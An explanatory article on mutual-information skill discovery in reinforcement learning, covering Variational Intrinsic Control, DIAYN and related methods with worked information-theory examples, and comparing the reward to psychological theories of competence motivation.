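# Mutual-information skill discovery as a machine drive for mastery

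## Skills, mutual information and the motive for competence

Mutual-information skill discovery is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Most reinforcement learning rewards success at a task, such as winning a game or steering a robot to a target. In skill discovery, the agent has no task and learns a collection of different ways of acting, called skills. Its reward is high when an observer who saw only what happened in the world could tell which skill it was using. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), a paper from DeepMind, described an early method of this kind, and other researchers have since produced many variants.

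Psychologists have long written about a motive in people and animals that sounds rather similar to the machine reward. They call it competence motivation, and it is a liking for having effects on one's surroundings and becoming able to deal with them, regardless of any further benefit. Whether the two have anything important in common depends on exactly what the machine reward measures and what the psychologists meant.

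### Agents, rewards and skills

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment (such as a square on a grid or the angles of a robot's joints) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Learning adjusts the policy to increase the agent's expected total reward.

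Much of the field rests on what Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook calls the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* that computational models of motivation likewise tend to assume that any goal can be defined by a reward function.

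A designer usually writes the reward function with a task in mind. An intrinsic reward is computed by the agent from its own experience, for instance from how unexpected an observation was. Such a reward compares quantities inside the agent regardless of what they represent, so the same formula can work in a maze and on a robot arm.

The designer can fit several behaviours into one policy by adding a skill code z as an input. The policy becomes π(a|s,z), and each value of z selects a skill. The code can be a whole number from 1 to n, a string of n binary digits (which allows 2ⁿ skills) or a list of real numbers, in which case neighbouring codes should produce similar behaviour. At the start of a trial, the agent draws a code from a probability distribution called the skill prior and keeps it until the trial ends. The codes have no preset meaning. Before training, codes 1 and 2 may well produce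 the same aimless wandering, so the reward has to make the skills differ.

Gregor and colleagues call a skill an "option" and define it as a policy with a stopping condition. They distinguish skills only by their final state, so two skills that reach the same state by different routes count as one.

### Counting what an agent can do

Information theory supplies a way to count skills by their consequences. The entropy of an outcome S measures how uncertain it is:

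H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely outcomes 2 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.) Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Between the skill code Z and the outcome S it is

I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

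where H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, once we know the code. The first term is large when the skills between them reach many different states. The second is small when each skill reliably produces its own result. Variety alone earns nothing. If every skill ended in state A or state B on the toss of a coin, H(S) would be 1 bit, but so would H(S|Z), and the mutual information would be zero.

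Gregor and colleagues illustrate the idea with three skills. Skill 1 always leads to state A, while skills 2 and 3 always lead to state B. Suppose the agent draws the three codes with equal probability. It then reaches A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, so

H(S) = ⅓ log₂ 3 + ⅔ log₂ 1.5 = 0.528 + 0.390 = 0.918 bits

Each skill has only one possible result, so H(S|Z) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S), 0.918 bits. If the agent instead draws skill 1 half the time and skills 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each, A and B become equally likely, and both H(S) and the mutual information rise to 1 bit.

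Two outcomes allow at most 1 bit of mutual information, which corresponds to 2¹ = 2 distinguishable skills. Drawing the three skills equally often gives an effective number of about 1.9. The agent reaches 1 bit by drawing skill 1 half the time, however it divides the other half between skills 2 and 3. It could even drop skill 3, because skills 2 and 3 lead to the same outcome.

Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also compute it from the observer's side, as H(Z) − H(Z|S). When the three skills are equally likely, the observer starts with log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty about which one the agent used. If the agent is in state A, it must have used skill 1, so no uncertainty remains. If it is in state B, which happens two thirds of the time, skills 2 and 3 are equally likely, so 1 bit remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits, so the mutual information is again 1.585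 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

This second form is more practical because it only requires guessing the code from the state, which a neural network, called the discriminator, can learn to do. The first form uses H(S), and computing that directly requires the overall distribution of final states, which is hard to obtain in any large environment.

Mutual information also yields a reward for a single trial, equal to the logarithm of the code's probability after the observer sees the outcome minus the logarithm of its probability before. When the three codes are equally likely, a trial that ends in A raises the probability of the true code from 1/3 to 1, for a reward of 1.585 bits. A trial that ends in B raises it from 1/3 to 1/2, for a reward of 0.585 bits. Over many trials the reward averages 0.918 bits, which is the mutual information.

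Skill 1 has a higher reward, so an agent that can adjust its skill prior will choose it more often. This incentive disappears when the probabilities reach 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, because every skill then has a reward of 1 bit. If the designer has fixed the prior at equal probabilities, the agent has to improve by changing its behaviour. If it can reach a third state, C, using skill 3 to go there would make all three skills distinguishable and raise the average reward to 1.585 bits. The method discovers skills because of this pressure. But the calculation doesn't depend on what A, B and C are, or on whether they are hard to reach.

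### White's case against drives

In the 1940s, the leading account of motivation in experimental psychology was Clark Hull's drive theory. As *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) summarises it, a bodily deficit such as a lack of food or water creates a drive, which pushes the animal to act, and the animal learns whatever responses reduce the drive. In this theory, the animal's natural condition is rest, and it acts only to return to that condition.

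The review *On what motivates us* lists several anomalies, including hungry rats that put up with painful electric shocks to explore an unfamiliar place. Harry Harlow found that rhesus monkeys would keep working at mechanical puzzles for no reward. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* (Di Domenico and Ryan, 2017) reports that when Harlow introduced rewards, the monkeys explored the puzzles less of their own accord than monkeys that had never received any.

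Several researchers tried to save the theory by adding drives to explore or to manipulate, which meant inventing a drive for each observation that did not fit. More seriously, exploring does not seem to consume anything or end a drive the way eating ends hunger, and animals often seek out stimulation that the theory should count as an unpleasant drive. The psychoanalyst Otto Fenichel proposed instead that people explore and master things to reduce their anxiety about the unfamiliar. This explains why an animal inspects something new cautiously, but it explains less well why an animal goes looking for novelty and appears to enjoy it.

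The psychologist Robert White brought these objections together in an influential paper, *Motivation reconsidered* (White, 1959). White did not deny that hunger and thirst move animals to act, but argued that drives leave out a motive he called effectance, a propensity to have effects on the environment. Robert Woodworth had written in 1918 of behaviour connected simply to the "pleasure of being a cause", a phrase that Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) identify as anticipating White.

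Effectance operates between bodily emergencies and does not arise from a deficit. White described it as "what the neuromuscular system wants to do when it is otherwise unoccupied". Its satisfaction comes from the activity itself, not from a final act like eating. White called this satisfaction the feeling of efficacy, and explained in a 1963 monograph that it does not require success. Someone exploring cannot know in advance what will happen, so the feeling requires only that they act and notice that something happened as a result.

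*Mastering uncertainty* (Deterding, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from video games. A player can die without clearing a room of monsters and still enjoy how each button press reliably sets off a showy attack.

White distinguished this motive from competence, which White used to mean a person's existing capacity to interact effectively with the environment. In White's account, people build competence largely as a by-product of activity they pursue for the feeling of efficacy. White also thought that interest lasts only while actions keep producing something a little different, and that it subsides once a situation "no longer presents new possibilities". Deterding and colleagues remark that without some such condition, it would be hard to explain why people do not pop bubble wrap forever.

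### Competence as a basic need

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built White's idea into self-determination theory, now one of the most widely used theories of human motivation. The theory grew out of their experiments on intrinsic motivation, which in psychology means doing something because it is interesting rather than for a separate outcome. Paying people for an activity they already enjoyed made them less inclined to do it afterwards. Compared with no feedback, positive feedback on their performance made people more inclined to return to the activity, and negative feedback made them less inclined.

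In 1980 Deci and Ryan explained the feedback results by a need for competence. They argued that people learn from praise that they are effective, and from criticism that they are not. A later experiment by Robert Vallerand and Greg Reid supported this explanation, since feedback affected motivation by changing how competent people felt. However, positive feedback helped only if people also felt responsible for having done well.

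The finished theory has three basic needs: competence, autonomy (acting by one's own volition) and relatedness (connection with others). Deci and Ryan take these needs to be innate, as Hull took drives to be, but by "need" they mean a condition for psychological health, as water is a condition for a plant's growth. A person is not necessarily trying to satisfy it. Playing helps children only if it lets them feel capable, "but they do not play to feel competent". Similarly, a pianist absorbed in a piece is trying to play the music, though he would not enjoy it if the notes were beyond him.

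White used "competence" to mean an ability, whereas self-determination theory treats it chiefly as an experience. Ryan and Deci (2002) defined it as a felt sense of confidence and effectance in action rather than an attained skill. Their definition also mentions opportunities to exercise one's capacities, and their 2017 definition adds opportunities to expand them. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) show from the theory's own texts that the word now covers causing an effect, doing a task well and becoming more capable, which need not occur together.

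### Four views of the machine reward

An agent's reward for distinguishable outcomes resembles effectance in that both work without an outside task and attach to having an effect, whether or not the effect is useful. But the interest White described fades, whereas the agent with three skills keeps collecting its 1 bit per trial for as long as it runs. An intrinsic reward is also, by construction, the quantity that learning increases, while a need in Deci and Ryan's sense may never be the aim of anything a person does.

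Some researchers treat the mutual-information reward as a model of competence motivation, or of part of it, and Lintunen and colleagues match two of the best-known methods to particular aspects of the psychological concept. Others would call the reward a poor substitute, arguing that competence involves getting better at goals one has chosen, which learning progress (the rate at which success at a goal changes) captures more directly.

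Another view is that the reward is empowerment under a new name. Empowerment is the largest mutual information an agent could achieve between its actions and their results. The most deflationary view is that skill discovery involves no motive and is only a training method that prepares useful behaviours for later tasks. Gregor and colleagues' account supports both views. They present their algorithm as a way to estimate and maximise empowerment, and they also compare it to unsupervised learning, in which a program finds representations of data that later tasks can use.

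Whether the reward models competence or is a form of empowerment is partly a matter of wording, but each view has its own implication. If the reward models competence, skills that an observer can tell apart should amount to some kind of mastery. If it is empowerment, an agent that maximises it should prefer situations in which it can still do many different things.

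## Variational intrinsic control: rewarding skills that their end states reveal

We can calculate mutual information by hand for three skills and two outcomes, but a robot with a camera may never see the same image twice, and nobody can list the probabilities of all the outcomes it could cause. Gregor and colleagues needed a way to estimate mutual information for an agent that can only try its skills and see where they end. They took the main idea from an earlier DeepMind paper, *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015). "Variational" here means approximating an unknown probability distribution with a learned one.

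### A bound the agent can estimate

Each trial starts in a state s₀ and ends in a final state s_f, and the skill prior p(z|s₀) may depend on the starting state. With the starting state included, the two forms of the mutual information are:

I(Z;S_f|s₀) = H(S_f|s₀) − H(S_f|s₀,Z)

I(Z;S_f|s₀) = H(Z|s₀) − H(Z|s₀,S_f)

The second, more practical form requires the posterior p(z|s₀,s_f), which is the probability that the agent was using skill z, given where it started and finished. By Bayes' rule,

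p(z|s₀,s_f) = p(s_f|s₀,z) p(z|s₀) / Σ p(s_f|s₀,z′) p(z′|s₀)

where the sum runs over every skill z′. The agent knows its own prior, but p(s_f|s₀,z) depends on how the environment responds to each action along every path from s₀ to s_f. Running the skill gives the agent samples of where it ends, not the probability of any particular ending. The sum needs the same unknown probability for all the other skills, and all of these values shift whenever the policy changes. Earlier work on empowerment relied on the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which essentially enumerates all the states. Mohamed and Rezende point out that its cost grows exponentially, which limits it to small problems.

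The way round this is to let a discriminator, written q(z|s₀,s_f), stand in for the posterior. The following identity shows what the substitution costs:

E[log p(z|s₀,s_f)] = E[log q(z|s₀,s_f)] + E[KL(p‖q)]

Here E is an average over trials, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) when outcomes follow p. It measures how far q is from p, and is zero if they match and positive otherwise. The left-hand side is −H(Z|s₀,S_f), so dropping the KL term leaves a lower bound on the mutual information:

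I(Z;S_f|s₀) ≥ H(Z|s₀) + E[log q(z|s₀,s_f)]

David Barber and Felix Agakov had derived this bound for general use, and Mohamed and Rezende brought it to reinforcement learning. With the bound, the environment's probabilities affect only how often each final state occurs, so the agent can estimate the average by running trials, without a model of the environment.

In the earlier example of three equally likely skills, skill 1 leads to A and skills 2 and 3 lead to B, so the true mutual information is 0.918 bits. Suppose the discriminator always identifies skill 1 correctly, but in state B it assigns a probability of 0.9 to skill 2 and 0.1 to skill 3. The log probability it assigns to the correct skill in B then averages −1.737 bits, whereas the best possible average is −1. Since B occurs two thirds of the time, the bound is 0.918 − ⅔ × 0.737 = 0.427 bits. As training moves the two probabilities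 towards ½, the bound rises to 0.918, and it can rise further only if the skills change. A poor discriminator can make the estimate of the agent's control too low, but on average never too high.

### The reward and the training loop

The reward for a single trial has the same form as in the three-skill example, with the discriminator's guess in place of the true posterior:

r = log q(z|s₀,s_f) − log p(z|s₀)

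Its average over trials is the lower bound.

Gregor and colleagues first tried this on a grid where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. After each step, the environment pushed the agent in a random direction with probability 0.2. They gave the agent 30 skills and fixed the prior at 1/30 for each, so −log p was always ln 30, or 3.40 nats. If the discriminator gives the true skill a probability q close to 1, the reward is about 3.4 nats. If it gives all 30 skills equal probability, the reward is zero. If it is confident in a wrong skill and gives the true one a probability of only 0.01, the reward is ln 0.01 + ln 30 = −4.61 + 3.40 = −1.2 nats. The penalty grows without limit as the true skill's probability approaches zero.

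The training loop, as Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022) set it out in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, repeats these steps:

1. In state s₀, the agent draws a code z from the skill prior.
2. It follows the policy π(a|s,z) until the skill stops in some state s_f.
3. A training step raises the probability that the discriminator gives to z after seeing s₀ and s_f.
4. The agent computes the reward r.
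5. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase r.
6. A further step makes z more likely in the skill prior if r was above the average for s₀, and less likely if it was below.
7. The next trial starts from s_f.

The running average in step 6 also estimates how much control the agent has in each starting state, because r averages to the mutual information available from s₀. Step 6 is optional, and most later methods keep the prior fixed, partly because a learned prior can collapse onto a few skills. One example is *IR-VIC* (2019), which uses the same bound to find sub-goals.

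A correct guess serves the objectives of both the policy and the discriminator, so their training is cooperative. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a communication game in which the policy encodes a message in its path and the discriminator decodes it.

In the grid world, the agent learned 30 skills that each led to a different small area. Nobody had specified these destinations, and another training run could assign them differently. Each skill had a 0.05 probability of stopping at any step, so it lasted 20 steps on average. Because a skill could end at any moment, the agent did best by going to that skill's area promptly and staying there despite the pushes. It acquired this modest competence with no reward for reaching any particular place.

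### Instability and the penalty on new states

The results above used a linear function to represent the policy's values, and a small set of skills. When Gregor and colleagues used neural networks instead, the algorithm failed. They suggest that the reward was too noisy and kept changing as the agent learned. The reward came from a discriminator that was still learning from the policy's latest behaviour. Training worked again when they alternated between holding the reward fixed while the policy trained and holding the policy fixed while the discriminator trained. Even then, only some runs with continuous skill codes succeeded.

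The other failure is that the algorithm discourages exploration. An agent that happens to reach a new state may have found the destination for a new skill, which would increase its control. However, the discriminator hasn't been trained on that state and will probably misidentify the skill, so the agent receives a low reward and learns to avoid the state. With 30 skills, the reward can be 3.4 nats in a familiar state. In an unfamiliar one, it is about zero if the discriminator gives every skill equal probability, and negative if it confidently picks the wrong skill. Gregor and colleagues found that the algorithm described the skills available in a familiar region well but did not explore new regions.

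Strouse and colleagues measured this effect in a world with four rooms and 104 states, where the agent started each 20-step trial in one corner. It could reach 103 states in that time, so it could learn at most 103 distinguishable skills. Their basic agent used a fixed prior over 128 codes and a discriminator that received only the final state. It never learned more than about 30 effective skills and barely left the first room.

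They argue that a discriminator's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Several skills may end in the same state, in which case the reward should be low. Or the discriminator may have been trained on too little data, in which case the agent should go back and collect more. To separate the two cases, they trained several discriminators and gave the agent a bonus for disagreement among them, equal to the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If one discriminator assigns all its probability to skill 1 and another assigns all of it to skill 2, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each individual prediction has an entropy of zero, so the bonus is 1 bit. If both discriminators split their probability evenly between the two skills, the bonus is zero. Agents with the bonus explored all four rooms, and the best runs learned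 about 90 skills. A simpler bonus for rarely visited states worked about as well in this small world.

Božić and colleagues think the low reward for new states is consistent with the idea of empowerment. They reason that an empowered agent must be able to perceive its own influence, so it should prefer states where it can tell which skill brought it there and be neutral about states it is seeing for the first time. But this makes the reward depend on what the discriminator has learned so far. If only one skill ever reaches a new state, the true posterior for that skill is 1, and a reward based on the exact mutual information would give the skill full credit from the first visit. The penalty therefore comes from the gap between q and the true posterior, and the success of the disagreement bonus is consistent with this explanation.

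### Using actions as the skills

Gregor and colleagues responded to both problems with a second algorithm, which has no skill codes. One policy, p(a_t|h_t), chooses each action a_t from the history h_t of observations and actions so far. A second policy, q(a_t|h_t,x_f), has the same history but also knows the final observation x_f, and training teaches it to infer which action the agent took. The reward for a trial adds up the difference at every step:

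r = Σ [log q(a_t|h_t,x_f) − log p(a_t|h_t)]

The reward for an action measures how much easier the action is to guess once we know how the trial ended. Suppose an agent turns left or right at a junction with equal probability, and the two corridors lead to different rooms. If the agent finishes in the left-hand room, q can give the left turn a probability of 1, and the reward for that action is ln 1 − ln ½ = 0.69 nats. If the corridors rejoin and the agent's final position doesn't depend on the turn it took, both policies give the left turn a probability of ½ and the reward is zero.

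This is easier to train because the actions to be guessed, such as "left", have fixed meanings. In the first algorithm, skill 17 has no meaning until training has linked it to a behaviour. Even random movement provides useful data about which actions lead where, so Gregor and colleagues could train q on exploratory trials as well as on the policy's own behaviour. They used recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier observations, for both policies.

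"Variational Intrinsic Control" tests the algorithm on a noise-free 25 by 25 grid divided into four rooms with narrow doorways. An agent moving at random for 25 steps rarely changes rooms and typically ends up about five squares from where it started, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. The trained agent went straight through the doorways, and its final positions covered the reachable squares almost evenly. Its average reward was 6.0 nats, which corresponds to about 403 (e^6.0) distinguishable final states. In a simulated three-dimensional environment, an agent that saw only small colour images reached 5.4 nats, or about 221 states, with 12 actions.

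Another test used a 6 by 6 grid containing three blocks that the agent could push. The agent's position alone could account for at most 36 states, or 3.6 nats. With trials of 15 actions, the average reaches 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 states, so most of the possibilities involve where the blocks end up. The training curves show that the agent first learned to move around and only later to use the blocks. The reward was not defined in terms of the blocks, but they mattered because moving them gave the agent more ways to produce a recognisable result.

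The most telling test used images of two handwritten digits side by side. Four of the agent's five actions moved one of the digits up or down by one, wrapping round between 9 and 0, and the fifth left both the same. After each action, the environment showed a randomly chosen handwritten example of each digit. There were 3.6 billion possible images but only 100 pairs of digits, and the agent could get from any pair to any other within ten actions. Its average reward was 4.6 nats, equivalent to about 99.5 of the 100 controllable states. Without any labels, it learned to recognise the digits and disregard the handwriting, because its actions could determine only the digits. In the four-room environment, adding two objects that drifted at random did not change how much control the agent achieved.

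Gregor and colleagues use such cases to distinguish their objective from rewards for learning to predict the world, since an agent can control an environment well without understanding much of it. In a small test of whether the training helps with a later task, they introduced a reward at one location in a 15 by 15 four-room grid after various amounts of practice without a task. Agents that had practised learned to collect it significantly faster than those that had not.

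In the second algorithm, however, the agent no longer has a code it can set to repeat a chosen behaviour. In their comparison of methods in *The Journey is the Reward*, Binas, Ozair and Bengio (2019) therefore mark it as one that does not learn skills. Gregor and colleagues suggest that the final observation can serve as the code, and q as the policy that carries it out. But in their experiments the agent acted on p, which has no information about where the trial will end.

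Binas and colleagues kept the codes but gave the discriminator a memory of the whole path, so that two routes to the same place can count as different skills. Their agent moved patches around a small image by applying forces to individual pixels, and a patch moved only if enough of the forces on it lined up. With 256 codes, the discriminator typically identified the right one after 9 steps, compared with 179 for random guessing.

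### Skills that react and sequences that do not

Both algorithms learn closed-loop behaviour, in which each action depends on the current state. An open-loop agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance and carries it out whatever happens. Without noise, both kinds of agent can reach the same states, but noise can knock an open-loop agent off course. In the first grid world, where the agent has a 0.2 probability of being pushed at each step, a 25-step sequence has only about a 0.4% chance of running undisturbed. A closed-loop agent can see that it has been pushed and walk back.

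The original definition of empowerment, by Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv in 2005, considered only open-loop sequences. As *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) recounts, Philippe Capdepuy later extended the definition to agents that react. Capdepuy's version uses directed information, which adds up what the actions so far reveal about each new state, given the states that came before it:

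Σ I(A₁,…,A_t; S_t | S₀,…,S_{t−1})

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, explain why the closed-loop maximum is never lower than the open-loop one. An agent that can react to what it sees can also ignore it, so its choices include every fixed sequence of actions.

To measure the difference, Gregor and colleagues trained both kinds of agent with the second algorithm in noisy grid worlds. They gave the open-loop agent only the starting and final states. The figures are effective numbers of distinguishable final states, calculated as e raised to the average reward in nats.

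| World | Grid size | Steps | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 6 × 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open grid | 6 × 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open grid | 10 × 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open grid | 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms | 9 × 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms | 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms | 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest world, the closed-loop agent could reliably reach about 46 states and the open-loop agent about 5. Extra steps helped the open-loop agent little because each one added noise. Noise reduced the number of reachable states even for the closed-loop agent, which could react to it. A grid of the same size without noise had given about 403 states in the same number of steps.

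The comparison also matters for measuring control. Mohamed and Rezende's agent reacted to its surroundings when it acted, and used fixed action sequences only to estimate how much control each state offered. But such an open-loop measure undervalues places where the agent must adjust its actions to what it observes, and an agent guided by the measure will avoid them. Gregor and colleagues demonstrated this in a hazardous grid world, where a safe corridor scored higher on the open-loop measure than a larger area that an agent could cross by reacting to what it observed.

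### A bias in random environments

Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, found a flaw in the second algorithm. In stochastic environments, its reward is biased and can lead the agent to settle on suboptimal behavior. Kwon treats the whole trajectory as the skill, including the states the agent passes through. The skill therefore determines the final state, so the mutual information between them equals H(S_f), the entropy of the final state.

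The reward falls short of this because it counts only the actions. Someone who knows where a trial ended can also make better guesses about how the environment responded along the way, and the missing part is

Σ [log p(s_{t+1}|h_t,a_t,s_f) − log p(s_{t+1}|h_t,a_t)]

In a deterministic environment, each action has one possible result, so both probabilities are 1 and nothing is missing.

Suppose one action always leads to A, while another leads to B or C with equal probability. The reward in the second algorithm is highest, at 1 bit, when the agent takes each action half the time. The final states then have probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, and an entropy of 1.5 bits. Adding the missing term gives the agent an extra bit of reward whenever it takes the second action, so it takes that action more often, up to two thirds of the time. A, B and C are then equally likely, and the entropy reaches its maximum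 of 1.585 bits.

Kwon proposes two fixes. In the first, the agent learns a model of the environment's transition probabilities so that it can compute the missing term. The second uses a Gaussian mixture model, which represents a probability distribution as a weighted sum of bell curves.

By Kwon's measure, the closed-loop figures in the noisy grid worlds are too low. The open-loop figures are unaffected because a fixed sequence of actions includes no random responses, so correcting the closed-loop figures would widen the gap between the two.

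It is less clear whether the correction measures control better. The extra bit in the example comes from a coin that the agent doesn't influence. In the first algorithm, where the skill is a code that the agent draws before it acts, the coin toss would raise H(S_f) and H(S_f|Z) equally and add nothing to the reward. The two measures can differ widely, as they do for the digit images. If every image were equally likely at the end of a trial, the entropy of the final image would be about 22 nats, of which about 17.4 would come from the random handwriting. The uncorrected reward was 4.6 nats, almost exactly the logarithm of the 100 pairs that the agent could choose between.

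## Diversity Is All You Need and its variants

Gregor and colleagues tested variational intrinsic control mostly on grids and small images, where the agent picks from a handful of actions. A robot is harder to control, because the agent must set the force at every joint at each step. In *Diversity Is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) revised the method, and their simulated robots learned to run, hop and flip without a task reward. Researchers usually call this method DIAYN, and many later methods build on it.

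### The objective

DIAYN maximises

I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S)

where Z is the skill code, S is a state the agent visits while using that skill, and A is its action there. The first term rewards the agent when the states it visits reveal its skill. The second is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows the state but not the skill, so it rewards variety across the whole set of skills. The third term, which the objective subtracts, measures how much the action gives away about the skill to someone who already knows the state.

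The objective in Diversity Is All You Need subtracts the mutual information between skills and actions given the state, so skills have to differ in their effects. If a robot hand grips a cup harder and the cup doesn't move, an observer sees no change, so the extra force should not count as a new skill.

Writing each mutual information as a difference of entropies gives

(H[Z] − H[Z|S]) + H[A|S] − (H[A|S] − H[A|S,Z])

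H[A|S] cancels, which leaves

H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z]

H[Z] is largest when the agent draws all codes equally often. The term −H[Z|S] is largest when each state determines the skill. H[A|S,Z] rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible.

As in variational intrinsic control, a discriminator stands in for the true posterior, which gives a lower bound on the objective. The reward at each step is

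r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

and the learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, adds the reward for random actions separately. With 50 equally likely codes, the agent can earn up to ln 50 = 3.9 nats at each step, or about 3,900 nats over a trial of 1,000 steps. But a choice among 50 codes carries only 3.9 nats of information, so most of this total is payment for remaining recognisable.

Subtracting log p(z) affects what the agent learns, even though the term is constant if the prior is fixed. Without it, the reward would be log q(z|s), which is never above zero, so in an environment where a trial ends when the robot falls, the agent would do best to fall at once. Subtracting log p(z) keeps the reward at zero or above as long as the discriminator does no worse than chance, so the agent gains by staying upright.

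### Three changes from variational intrinsic control

The first change is a fixed skill prior. Variational intrinsic control allows the agent to learn the prior, and Eysenbach and colleagues show that for a given set of skills the best choice is

p(z) ∝ exp(E[log q(z|s)])

Suppose there are two skills, and the discriminator always gives the first a probability of 0.9 when the agent is using it, but gives the second only 0.3. The formula then sets their prior probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. This raises the mutual information for the current skills, just as drawing skill 1 more often did in the three-skill example. But the weaker skill now gets fewer trials to improve, so it falls further behind and the next update lowers its probability again.

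Eysenbach and colleagues call this the "Matthew effect", after the sociologist Robert Merton's term for how well-known scientists gain still more recognition. They compared fixed and learned priors with 50 skills on three simulated control tasks. With a learned prior, the effective number of skills fell about tenfold.

Eysenbach and colleagues present this experiment as a comparison with variational intrinsic control, but they ran DIAYN with a learned prior, so it tests only that feature and not variational intrinsic control as a whole. Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* that Gregor and colleagues had used a fixed prior in their own experiments with skill codes.

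The second change is that the discriminator guesses the skill from every state in a trial, not only the last. The agent is therefore rewarded at each step for being recognisable, instead of once at the end. When Achiam and colleagues ran both methods with the same learning algorithm, DIAYN learned faster, which they attributed to this denser reward.

DIAYN's skills can pass through the same states, even though the agent is rewarded at every state for making its skills distinguishable. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with an agent that started in a narrow hallway leading to a large room. All its skills went down the hallway, where they were hard to tell apart, because they could earn more reward by spreading out in the room. Overlap still reduces the reward, however. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DIAYN tends to keep two skills from ending in the same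 state even if the states on the way there clearly distinguish them.

The third change is a reward for random actions. Two skills might be distinguishable only by a tiny difference in position, which is not the intended kind of diversity. But if both act randomly, they will visit the same states unless they are far apart, so the randomness should push them away from each other. It should also make each skill robust to disturbances.

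The weight on the randomness term has to be tuned. In a test with a point moving around a box, a low weight produced skills that travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unexplored. A higher weight produced more varied states, and an even higher one made the skills hard to tell apart. Eysenbach and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 in their main experiments.

Diversity Is All You Need also derives the ideal solution for two skills on a square grid. Each skill moves at random within its own half of the grid. Near the border, a skill has to act less randomly to avoid crossing over, so the objective favours short borders, such as a doorway between two rooms. The ideal skill here has no destination and needs only enough control to stay on its own side.

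Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that random actions need not take skills to new states. In their five-state world, the agent's first action takes it to one of two "label" states or to a state that reveals an unknown fact about the world. Its later actions have no effect. Two skills can achieve the highest possible score if each goes to its own label state and then acts at random, because the state identifies the skill and the actions are as random as possible. The agent then never learns the fact. The proof concerns exact solutions to the objective, not what a neural network would learn in practice, but it shows that the argument for randomness assumes that actions move the agent around.

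### What the robots learned

In two classic control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, some of the skills solved the task in different ways. Some of the balancing skills kept the pole still at various points along the track, while others rocked it back and forth. In most of the successful driving skills, the car backed up first to gain speed.

The more striking results came from three simulated robots. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve. According to the main text, none of its skills made it walk in a straight line, although the claim in an appendix is only that most made it move in arcs.

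Eysenbach and colleagues scored the finished skills on each robot's standard benchmark task, which rewards moving forward quickly. Some of the hopper's skills scored at least 1,000, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for algorithms trained on the task itself. Others fell over immediately and scored less than 100. The ant's benchmark also rewards staying upright, so a robot that does nothing scores about 1,000, and no learned skill did better. The skill-learning reward doesn't favour moving in a straight line, because the discriminator can recognise an arc just as easily.

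Running was therefore one of many skills the method produced, and someone with a task in mind had to pick it out. Eysenbach and colleagues took the best skill for each benchmark and trained it further on the task reward. All three robots learned faster this way than from scratch, not counting the steps spent on skill discovery.

Diversity Is All You Need also trained a second policy, a controller that chose which skill to use for the next 10 or 100 steps. The controller learned to make the half-cheetah jump hurdles and the ant visit a series of waypoints, and on both tasks it outperformed several standard algorithms that had no skills to use. The ant did even better when the discriminator received only its centre of mass as input, because the skills then had to differ in where they moved the ant.

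A final test used the discriminator to find the skill most likely to have produced a given demonstration. The half-cheetah copied standing upright, flipping and landing on its face, but not a handstand.

### What has to reveal the skill

Limiting the ant's discriminator to its centre of mass changed what the ant practised, and in general the discriminator's input affects which skills an agent learns. *VendiRL* (2025) describes a common template for these methods, in which the discriminator predicts the code from some function of the agent's path, and the choice of function determines which differences count. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes one example, DUSDi, which rewards skills for affecting chosen variables and penalises them for affecting the rest.

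Three other methods change the evidence used to tell skills apart. VALOR, by Achiam and colleagues, uses the whole path. DADS, which Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, uses the step from one state to the next. Baumli, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Variational Intrinsic Control*, use the change from the first state to the last.

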